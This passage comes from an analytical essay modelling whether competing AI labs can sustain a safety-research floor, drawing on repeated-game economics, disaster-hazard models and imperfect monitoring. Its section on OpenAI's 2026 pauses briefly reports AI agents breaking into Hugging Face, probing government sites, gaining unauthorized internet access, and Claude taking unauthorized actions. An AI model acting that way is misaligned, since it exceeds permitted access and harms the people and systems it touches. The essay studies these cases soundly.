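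Cooperation among real players unravels much more slowly. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments and reports a new one at New York University. Students played up to 30 games, each with a known length of four or eight rounds, and changed partners between games. Some had payoffs that favoured cooperation (a small temptation to defect and a small loss from cooperating alone), and others had less favourable ones.

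In eight-round games with favourable payoffs, cooperation in the first round rose to nearly 90% as students gained practice, while cooperation in the last round became rare. Most students learned to cooperate until a certain round and defect afterwards. That round moved earlier by about one round for every ten games they played. Simulations based on the students' behaviour still showed cooperation in the early rounds after 1,000 games. But in four-round games with unfavourable payoffs, first-round cooperation soon fell to about 20%.

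Eight rounds with unfavourable payoffs produced about as much first-round cooperation as four rounds with favourable ones. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating required the same confidence in the other player in both versions. Longer games therefore seem to increase cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, and less because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds.

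To apply their measure of confidence to the two labs, suppose a lab must choose between grim trigger and breaching in every period, and ignores discounting. With eight periods left, it should choose grim trigger if it is at least 15% confident that its rival will do the same. With four periods left it needs to be 40% confident, with three 67%, and with two even certainty is not enough. AI developers, who have no practice at this game, might keep a safety floor for some time even if they knew when the competition would end, but they would probably abandon it in the last few periods, when they were building their most capable systems.

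### A finish that rewards the winner

The analysis so far assumes that no lab can influence the end of the competition. Ivaldi and colleagues also consider a version in which one of the two firms makes the decisive innovation and collects a large reward. They assume that cheating on the agreement doesn't change a firm's chance of innovating, so the reward adds equally to the value of cheating and the value of cooperating, and the threshold is the same as when an outsider innovates. That assumption is unlikely to hold for AI, where a lab that moves compute from safety into capability research improves its chance of finishing first.

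Let x be the amount by which one period's breach raises a lab's expected winnings in that period. It is the chance that the competition is decided in that period, multiplied by the increase in the lab's chance of winning and by the size of the prize. Breaching alone now pays T + x, so the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − C + x)/(T − P + x).

To estimate x, suppose the prize is worth 100, or ten years of profit under the agreement. In the earlier example, a lab that breached did research at about 1.3 times its rival's pace, enough for a lead of about three and a half months after a year. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a contest in which each month's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 1.08. On that assumption, the lead raises the lab's chance of winning from 50% to about 56.5%. With h = 0.35, the competition has a 30% chance of being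 decided that year, so x is about 1.9 and the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.66. A lab with a δ of 0.64, which kept the floor before, would now breach it.

This calculation assumes that the lead disappears after a year. If both labs race at the same speed after the breach, the lab that broke the agreement could keep its lead and collect the extra x every year. The threshold would then be (T − C + x)/(T − P), or 0.79. If x exceeds 4, the difference between C and P, no amount of patience is enough, because leading an open race is worth more than keeping the agreement.

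The extreme case is a winner-take-all race, in which any lead guarantees victory. With the same prize and h, x would be almost 15. Even if the lead lasted only a year, the threshold would be 0.84, and if it lasted longer, the floor could not survive. A high h therefore weakens the floor more in a race for a prize than in an ordinary market, because it both lowers δ and makes a breach more profitable.

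Gan's results also suggest that the prize could matter far more than ordinary impatience. In Gan's model, each of three racing labs would need an 8.3% cut in cumulative risk to accept one more month of delay. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that figure, discounting for 0.25, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates for 0.5. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would spend half their compute on capability research. The breakdown is therefore a possible explanation for such a race, but it isn't evidence that real developers think this way.

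### When today's stakes are unusually high

The payoffs in the example either stay constant or grow steadily. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied cartels whose market is larger in some periods than in others. An earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), explains the reasoning in detail. All firms observe demand before choosing their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, so it gains more from cheating when demand is strong. Its punishment, the loss of future profits, is the same in a boom as in a slump because demand in one period doesn't help predict demand in the next. Collusion is therefore hardest in a boom. Above a certain level of demand, firms have to lower the agreed price to remove the temptation to cheat, much as Bagwell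 and Staiger's countries raise their agreed tariffs when trade is heavy.

Suppose this year's payoffs are k times their usual size, while later payoffs are normal. The gain from a breach is 6k, and the loss is still 4 in each later year, so the labs need a δ of at least 6k/(6k + 4). When stakes double, the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Labs with a δ of 0.8 could hold the floor until k reached about 2.7. With h = 0.35 and a δ of 0.64, they could hold it only until this year's stakes were about 17% higher than usual.

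The historical evidence is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars during high demand among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, and to cement prices, which tended to move against the business cycle. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But prices moved against the cycle more in industries with high profit margins than in others, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

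Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that today's demand does not predict tomorrow's. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* drops that assumption. When demand is cyclical, firms still gain most from cheating during booms, but find it hardest to collude during recessions, when a price war would cost them little future profit. Collusion therefore depends on the expected direction of the market as well as its current size.

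An approaching capability threshold, such as the point at which AI systems can do most AI research, could fit either pattern. If the first lab to cross it gains a lasting lead, the months before it resemble the top of a boom, because a small gain in speed is worth a great deal and there may be little competition left afterwards in which to punish a breach. If several labs cross it and go on competing for a much larger market, those months resemble the start of a boom. Current profits are small compared with the future profits that a breach would put at risk, so the floor should be easier to keep before the threshold than in a stagnant market.

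Growth in the stakes could make a large difference. With r = 0.10 and h = 0.50, the floor fails if the stakes are constant but holds if they grow by 9% a year, and revenue has grown much faster than that. A ChatGPT summary of Anthropic's filing for a public share offering, published in *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), puts the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year. According to Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*, investors are counting on about four times as much two years later. That implies growth of around 0.7 a year, enough to make ρ negative even with h = 0.50.

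A negative ρ can't last, since it would give future profits an infinite value. Fudenberg and Koh rule it out by assuming that firms discount the future faster than their profits grow when they advance together. Revenue growth is also an imperfect measure of γ. Growth in the difference between C and P deters a breach, but a company's revenue could soar while that difference stayed the same.

Growth may attract newcomers too. Vasconcelos's *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* shows that the threat of entry can completely undermine collusion among existing firms, even if they could collude perfectly once the newcomer had arrived. Cheating becomes more attractive because the price war that follows delays the newcomer's entry. AI developers might similarly see some advantage in an open race if it kept smaller companies from catching up.

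### How long developers expect the contest to last

Some forecasts imply a very short race. Gan's model uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes only 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the race ended at a random time, after 18 months on average, h would be 0.67. With r = 0.10 and constant stakes, δ would be 0.46, too low to sustain the floor in the example.

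Anthropic's plans are consistent with a race whose finish matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as saying that the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In his November essay, Amodei called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, another name for a closed loop. The word "stretch" suggests that he expects the danger to pass, but it does not show whether he expects the competition to continue afterward.

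Investors may shorten developers' horizons further. In *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, Gerut (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's backers expected a stock market valuation of at least $2 trillion, although the company had barely turned a profit. Mowshowitz estimates that it has also committed to spend about $800 billion on compute. The expected valuation and the spending commitment both put pressure on Anthropic to earn more soon. OpenAI's Sam Altman seems to share the concern about investor pressure. According to Berkowitz, Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

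But financing could also make developers more patient. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash at Anthropic and notes that its founders will keep control through a special class of share, which should protect them from impatient shareholders. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Investors who pay a price that values a barely profitable company at $2 trillion must also care a great deal about distant profits. Whether that supports a floor depends on which profits they expect. A collapse into racing would cost them money if they expect a share of a large and lasting market, but a breach could make their shares more valuable if they are paying for the chance that Anthropic wins outright.

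On the opposing view, nobody will win outright for many years. Customers can switch to a better model, and being first to a capability may not stop rivals from reaching it soon afterwards. In Gan's contest, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. If the competition lasts ten years on average, h is 0.10 and δ is 0.82 even without growth. The labs could then keep the floor comfortably, provided a breach did not bring too large a share of the eventual prize.

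Developers can also affect h themselves. In Gan's scenario, a common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would lengthen the contest from 18 months to 69, which would reduce h to 0.17 and raise δ to 0.76. An agreement to slow down could therefore create some of the patience required to sustain it. However, that limit would cut capability research from 50% of compute to 0.06%. Halving research to 25% would lengthen the contest only to 22 months, and δ would still be only 0.53. A safety floor that took compute only from serving customers would not lengthen the contest at all.

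No one has measured ρ for these firms. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, and takes the 18 months from a scenario. Share prices do not resolve this uncertainty, because a high price could reflect a long contest, rapid growth or a good chance of winning the prize. With the same cost of capital, the forecasts above give a δ between 0.46 and 0.82. Developers trying to judge one another's patience face much the same range.

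## How a shared risk of disaster changes the incentives

A disaster bad enough to destroy the market for AI would ruin developers whether they had raced or held back. A developer that takes this risk into account has a reason to slow down even if no rival would retaliate against it for racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when that reason is strong enough to restrain two firms that care only about their own profits.

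### Speed, safety and hazard

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability, and a firm that pauses keeps the capability it has. Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm is pacing when it advances at speed g.

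The frontier is the capability level of the more capable firm. There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the level of safety. Once the frontier exceeds safety, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the likelihood of disaster per unit of time, may jump as soon as the frontier passes safety, and it never falls as the gap widens. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

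If a firm has capability A and its rival has B, the firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α is how fast its profit grows with its own capability and β is how fast its profit shrinks with the rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without risk. For each unit of current profit, that future is worth

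1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. With a constant hazard λ, the race is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is therefore worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra growth that both firms get by racing.

In most versions of the model, the hazard rises during a race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would give a race from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazards. It is an average of the hazards the firms would face during the race, with more weight on the early ones.

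### When firms race and when they pace

Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety, not on past actions. In the racing strategy, both firms always race. In the pacing strategy, both firms pace when they are level with each other and with safety. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response to the follower's racing.

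With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the theorem's cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table gives values per unit of current profit for one effective hazard in each range. In the fourth column, a leader with a small head start paces until its rival catches up, and then both race.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone, then both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
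| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.389 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 | Pacing |

Permanent pacing fails below the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), because a joint race is then worth more to each firm than pacing, and either firm can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does.

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but racing is still an equilibrium. The middle row is Fudenberg and Koh's example. A leader that slows down alone avoids risk for a while but loses its head start, so it earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. If the follower paced after catching up, slowing down would earn the leader 0.370. The leader therefore does better on average by slowing down if it is at least 17% confident that the follower would pace.

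Above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, a leader gains by temporarily slowing down even if its rival never does. Pacing is then an equilibrium, and constant racing is not.

The two cutoffs differ because a firm gives up less growth when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. If both slow from 1 to g, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one does, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps taking its business. An agreement is most useful between the cutoffs, since below them it would fail and above them a leader already has some reason to slow down without one.

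The cutoffs are high in practical terms. If a joint race makes profits grow at a rate of 0.4 a year, with α still twice β and g still 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4 a year, or an 18% and a 33% chance of disaster within a year. These firms would still race if they faced a 15% annual chance of losing everything.

Whether the pacing strategy leads to pacing also depends on where firms start. Firms whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety would have to pause for a long time, earning no extra profit from new capabilities while still exposed to the hazard. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, two equally capable firms will pause only if safety would catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If a joint race multiplied profits by 2.7 every year, this limit would be about six weeks. Amodei's warning that capabilities have begun to outrun the work of controlling them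 is therefore a reason to doubt that firms would still pause voluntarily.

### Patience, faster safety progress and grim trigger

In the two-lab example, labs needed a discount factor of at least 0.6 to keep the floor. Patience matters less in this model. If the hazard is the same at every distance beyond safety, neither the two cutoffs nor the effective hazard depends on r. Patience matters only when the hazard rises during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages.

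In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, with a slope of about 6.4. At r = 3, the effective hazard is 0.9, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. If r falls to 2, the effective hazard rises to about 1.12 and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If r rises to 8, the effective hazard falls to about 0.41 and racing is the only equilibrium.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because firms that limit their growth to the speed of safety progress then give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.3, firms race if g = 0.5. At g = 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so pacing becomes possible. At g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

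But faster safety progress does not always end the race. When the hazard rises in proportion to how far developers are ahead of safety, faster safety progress makes that lead grow more slowly, so the danger also builds more slowly. In the example with r = 3, as g approaches 1, racing remains an equilibrium for any hazard slope up to about 4, and pacing is impossible for any slope below about 2.

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind catches up but does not otherwise punish its rival. Fudenberg and Koh's third proposition adds grim trigger, with a permanent race as the threat, and allows a wider range of profit functions. Two firms that start level with safety can sustain permanent pacing if and only if, at every later point on the path, each values continued pacing at least as much as a permanent race. The proof that grim trigger sustains pacing assumes that the hazard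 never exceeds (1 − g)α, which ensures that a firm would carry out the threat to race.

In the earlier notation, this condition compares C with P and leaves out T. In the two-lab example, a lab that breached the floor earned 16 for a full period before its rival responded. Here the rival immediately sees a breach and speeds up, so there is no such period. A delay brings back the temptation to breach, a case Fudenberg and Koh also consider in this paper and in its companion, *Racing to Ruin*.

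Conversely, no threat can sustain permanent pacing if the firms value a race more than permanent pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's second theorem also rules out any other form of restraint when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). Each firm can guarantee itself the value of a joint race, and under these conditions no other path gives the two firms as much in total. The firms therefore race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts level with safety.

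With α = 2 and β = 1, the second condition requires a sum above 5. The example with r = 3 does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not rule out other arrangements in that case, although it does rule out permanent pacing.

More patient firms may have more profitable options than pacing, but not necessarily safer ones. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which two firms take turns racing, each waiting while the other races, when the hazard is constant and lies between the cutoffs and r + λ is below α. Each firm earns more than it would by pacing because its profits grow so fast during its own turn, but both run risks that pacing would avoid. Developers left to choose their own agreement might prefer one like this.

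The same theorem also puts an upper limit on the danger. If r exceeds α and safety advances at more than half of full speed, a firm can pause and rely on its rival's wish to survive, which guarantees each firm a minimum payoff in every equilibrium. A very dangerous path could not provide that payoff, so Fudenberg and Koh can calculate a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

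The model has only two firms. Adding a third that also holds back may not change much, but a third that races would set the frontier by itself. The hazard would then be as high as if every firm raced, so the others would gain no safety by holding back.

In the model, both firms also know the hazard, but no one has measured it for AI. If one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3, the second will race, so the more optimistic firm decides the outcome. Uncertainty makes racing more attractive even when both firms hold the same beliefs. Suppose r = 3 and both think a constant hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2. The average, 0.6, is above the lower cutoff of 0.5, yet racing is worth 0.406 and pacing only 0.400. If the hazard is 0, racing brings rapid growth for a long time, and this gain outweighs the loss from racing if the hazard is 1.2.

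Assuming that a disaster ends all profits makes restraint easier to sustain, but many accidents would hurt one company and leave the rest of the market intact. If a firm expected its profits to survive half of all disasters, it would treat a constant hazard of 0.9 as only 0.45 and would race.

The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because its firms ignore harm to anyone else. As Fudenberg and Koh note, any concern for that harm would make pacing easier to support. At a constant hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.400. If each firm also counted a loss of 0.38 to other people, slightly less than its own value under pacing, the two would be equal. A disaster that ended the whole industry would surely harm others by far more than the value of one company, so firms would need to give that harm only a little weight. The threat of having to pay damages could not create this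 concern, because a firm that has lost all its profits has nothing left to pay with.

### From a speed limit to an effort floor

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose how fast to develop capabilities, and safety progress comes from outside. A safety floor regulates effort that is supposed to produce safety progress. A variation on the model can show what difference this makes.

Suppose two labs each divide their research between capability and safety. If a lab devotes a share s to safety, its capability advances at a rate of 1 − s. The labs publish their safety research, and safety advances at three times the average of their two shares. At a floor of 25%, capability and safety both advance at 0.75, so the labs run no extra risk. If neither lab does any safety work, capability advances at 1 and safety does not advance.

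The labs give up a quarter of their growth when they all keep the floor. With α = 2 and β = 1, they prefer keeping it to racing if the effective hazard is at least 0.25, half the cutoff in the original example. The race is also more dangerous than before, because safety no longer advances by itself. With a hazard slope of 6.4 and r = 3, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.44.

If its rival does no safety work, the leader must devote 40% of its research to safety to keep the two levels together, because its own share counts for only half of the average. This slows its growth by 0.4α, so it would act alone only at an effective hazard above 0.8. Between 0.25 and 0.8, each lab wants the floor only if the other keeps it too. The upper cutoff is more than three times the lower one here, compared with twice in the original example, so labs that depend on each other's safety research have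 a greater need for an agreement.

A breach also does more damage because it slows safety progress as well as speeding up the breaching lab. If one lab abandons its safety work while the other keeps the 25% floor, the breaching lab speeds up from 0.75 to 1 and safety slows from 0.75 to 0.375. The gap between the frontier and safety then grows at 0.625, compared with 0.25 if safety had kept its original speed. The breaching lab bears part of the extra risk, which reduces its temptation to breach, but its rival bears it as well.

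When the labs share a risk of disaster, a floor can be too low to be useful. Under a 10% floor, capability advances at 0.9 and safety at 0.3, so capability still pulls ahead. The floor delays the danger if the hazard grows gradually with the gap between them, but if the hazard jumps to its full level once capability passes safety, the labs give up growth and gain almost nothing. Modest floors were easy to sustain in the earlier model because every unit of effort brought some benefit, which may not be true of disaster risk.

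If the labs instead take the compute from customers, as in one of Gan's cases, capability keeps advancing at full speed. A 25% floor would then leave safety behind at 0.75, so the labs would also need a speed cap.

### An earlier model with only one round

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which each team's main choice is how much effort to put into safety. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

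The disaster is equally bad for all the teams, but they also dislike losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this dislike enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams with μ = 1 and the highest enmity each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

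Information about capabilities makes the outcome worse. If the two teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The stronger team no longer has to guess how much safety to sacrifice, and a close rival forces it to sacrifice a lot. At half the enmity, the teams take full precautions when they know neither capability, but the chance of disaster is 42% when they know both.

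Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about transparency, because a firm that can see its rival's internal progress can respond before the rival has built a large lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree to take more precautions, but a single round gives them no way to enforce the agreement. Their warning about information may still apply near the end of a race, when a developer that learns its rival is close behind has little time left to lose by cutting corners.

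### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice halted part of its work in 2026 without any agreement with its rivals. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August. The company said it paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have a critical level of hacking ability. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold afterwards.

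OpenAI announced the second pause in late September and ended it on 1 October. This one covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that news of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again.

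These decisions partly resemble pacing. A leader that has moved beyond safety should stop until safety catches up, and OpenAI made its restart depend on better safeguards. The company accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model use it monitors. The decisions could still be restraint even though incidents came first, because an incident is evidence about the hazard, and a firm that learns the hazard is higher than it thought should slow down.

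Rivals' behaviour suggests a narrower explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have paused when their own safeguards failed rather than when the other's did. An incident that revealed a danger common to all frontier models should have worried Anthropic too, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that by 1 September Anthropic had paused some of its work after incidents involving its own models, and had already resumed most of it.

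A company would do the same to protect itself from lawsuits, lost customers and attacks on its own systems, even if it ignored the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone. The pauses were also short and partial, so a leader would have lost little of its head start. Compute was scarce too, so OpenAI may have had other uses for chips freed by a training pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription in early September to preserve capacity.

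The pauses are therefore better evidence that developers react to incidents than that they will restrain themselves for long without a pact. They do show that a leading developer will accept some loss to stop for a week or two while its rivals continue. But a safety floor would also require effort when no recent failure had made the danger obvious.

OpenAI's requests fit the range between the cutoffs, where firms want to slow down together but not alone. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each further step. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks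 before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal did not specify the first limit or the evidence a lab would need to pass it, so rivals would not yet have known what counted as a breach.

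## Noisy signals of compliance

The conditions so far assume that each lab sees exactly what its rival does. In the two-lab example, B knows at once when A moves 20 percentage points of its compute out of safety research. In practice, B can't see inside A's data centres and has to judge A's safety effort from public information.

### What a rival can see

Safety publications are the most direct evidence of compliance, but a lab chooses what to publish. A lab that publishes everything can look more diligent than one that does twice as much safety research and keeps most of it private. Papers also describe work from months earlier.

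A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and test results. It contains more information about the finished model than about the resources that went into it. A lab could halve its long-term safety research, run the same tests before release and publish much the same card.

Release dates are closer to what rivals care about. In the example, a breach puts a lab about three and a half months ahead after a year. But a lab can also release a model early because it found a better training method, opened a new data centre or decided to ship sooner.

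Staff moves are just as ambiguous. Safety researchers may leave because their employer cut their compute or because someone else offered them more money.

A developer with more reported incidents may be the more compliant one. Incidents depend partly on luck, and rivals hear mainly about those a developer discloses. A developer that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents than a careless one. If rivals treated every disclosed incident as evidence of a breach, they could punish the more careful developer, and developers would learn to disclose less.

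A rival with better access would still have to distinguish safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects this to be hard even for regulators who can demand documents.

### Missed breaches

Suppose the labs agree on a public signal that counts as an alarm. The detection probability, d, is the chance of an alarm in a period when one lab breaches the floor. The false-alarm probability, f, is the chance of an alarm in a period when both labs comply with it.

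The simpler case has missed breaches but no false alarms. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI development with overgrazing, arms races and other situations in which everyone would gain from restraint but each party gains by defecting. A revision of November 2026 added a result on imperfect detection, Proposition 8. The parties cooperate until the first alarm and defect forever afterwards. In the notation used here, this arrangement is an equilibrium if and only if, for every party,

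(1 − δ)(T − C) ≤ δd(C − P).

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/[(T − C) + d(C − P)].

When d = 1, the threshold is 0.6, as before. It rises to 0.75 if the labs miss half of all breaches, and to about 0.94 if they miss nine in ten. Patient enough labs can therefore tolerate almost any rate of missed breaches, because a small chance of losing a valuable future still outweighs a one-off gain.

Dasdan also proves that when the condition fails, no other arrangement based on the public signal can sustain permanent full cooperation, provided that a defector can always secure at least P. Computer proof checkers have verified the result. Applying it is harder because, as Dasdan acknowledges, the paper does not measure the discount factor or the detection probabilities for AI developers. Dasdan's suggestion that the condition fails for at least one developer is therefore a hypothesis. The proposition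 also leaves out false alarms, which change the result considerably.

### False alarms

Suppose again that any alarm ends cooperation for good. Let V be the value today of keeping the floor when no alarm has occurred yet, and let R = P/(1 − δ) be the value of a permanent race. A lab that keeps the floor gets C now. In the next period the agreement continues with probability 1 − f and collapses with probability f, so

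V = C + δ[(1 − f)V + fR].

Subtracting R from both sides and rearranging gives the amount a lab loses if the agreement collapses:

V − R = (C − P)/[1 − δ(1 − f)].

A breach brings in an extra T − C now and raises the chance of an alarm from f to d. It doesn't pay if

T − C ≤ δ(d − f)(V − R).

Substituting for V − R and solving for δ gives

**δ ≥ (T − C)/[(d − f)(C − P) + (1 − f)(T − C)].**

With d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the threshold is 6/7.5, or 0.8. Missing half of all breaches raises it from 0.6 to 0.75, and false alarms in one period out of 20 raise it to 0.8.

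Unlike missed breaches, false alarms can defeat labs of any patience. The threshold is below 1 only if

d/f > (T − P)/(C − P),

which is 2.5 in the example. An alarm must be more than two and a half times as likely after a breach as without one. The reason is that false alarms will end the agreement sooner or later whatever the labs do. At f = 0.05, an agreement that both labs keep lasts 20 periods on average, so even a lab that doesn't discount at all has only about 20 × 4 = 80 units to lose. That is enough to deter a breach. At f = 0.3 it has only about 13 units to lose. If d is still 0.5, a breach raises the chance of losing them by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 2.7 against a gain of 6.

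False alarms also lower the labs' payoffs when nobody cheats. At δ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the floor yields an average of 8.76 per period instead of 10, because the agreement has only a 60% chance of surviving its first ten periods. The average falls as the labs become more patient, because they give more weight to the long race after the collapse. At δ = 0.99 it is 6.67, barely more than the 6 they would get by racing from the start.

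### Release dates as an alarm

Monitoring release dates could produce values like these. Suppose a period lasts one year and a breach brings a lab's next model forward by 3.5 months. Suppose also that release dates vary for innocent reasons, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.1 months. If the labs treat any model that arrives more than 3.5 months early as an alarm, then f is 5% and d is 50%, as in the example.

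If innocent variation were twice as large, an alarm set to the same 5% false-alarm rate would catch only 21% of breaches, and the patience threshold would be 0.95. The forecasts considered earlier put developers' yearly δ between 0.46 and 0.82. The original threshold of 0.6 lies inside that range, 0.8 is near the top, and 0.95 is well above it.

An agreement that deters a lab from abandoning its safety work might not deter it from falling slightly below the floor. Suppose half a breach brings half the gain (3 units) and half the lead. The chance of an alarm then rises only from 5% to about 21%. At δ = 0.8, where a full breach is just deterred, the expected loss from half a breach is about 2.1 units, which is less than the gain. Deterring half a breach takes a δ of about 0.86, and smaller breaches require a still higher δ.

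Combining signals helps if they are independent. Suppose the labs also watch a second signal with the same f and d, and count an alarm only when both signals go off in the same year. False alarms fall to 0.25% and detection to 25%. The threshold rises to 0.86, but labs with a δ of 0.9 can still meet it, and the floor is worth 9.91 a year to them. Real signals are unlikely to be so independent, though. A lab with a new training method might release early and poach its rival's researchers in the same month without breaching the floor.

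### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Economists first encountered this problem in cartels. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler argued that secret price cutting is the greatest obstacle to collusion once newcomers are kept out. A firm that loses customers can't tell whether a rival offered them discounts or they left by chance. As Clarke (1983) summarises the point, apparent cheating may be only an outlying observation.

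Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, turned this into a repeated game. Firms sell identical goods and see the market price, but not one another's output. The price falls when a firm produces too much, but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again until the price next drops below the trigger.

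A firm that produces more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so no firm cheats. Price wars still happen, because low demand sometimes pushes the price down far enough to trigger one. Every firm knows that the others complied, but each still joins in the punishment. If they ignored low prices whenever they trusted one another, overproduction would carry no penalty and the trust would no longer be justified. No firm gains by sitting out a price war alone, because competitive output is its best response while the others compete.

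Green and Porter showed that occasional price wars can be part of a working cartel, whereas economists had usually taken them as a sign that the cartel had failed. A safety floor that relied on noisy signals would need similar temporary breakdowns. If developers returned to racing for a while after a suspicious release and then resumed the floor, that would not prove that anyone had cheated or that the agreement was worthless.

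But a price war gives customers lower prices, whereas a return to racing exposes the public to more dangerous AI development. A coincidence could trigger the race even if no lab had cheated, and going back to the safety floor would not undo a disaster that happened in the meantime. This is a strong reason to look for a penalty other than racing.

The model also assumes a stable industry, firms that know one another's costs, and a signal they all see. AI development is hardly stable, and developers often have private information about their rivals. The assumption that firms can't tell which of them cheated fits better when the signal is the general pace of progress than when it is one company's release date.

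### How long to punish and how easily to sound the alarm

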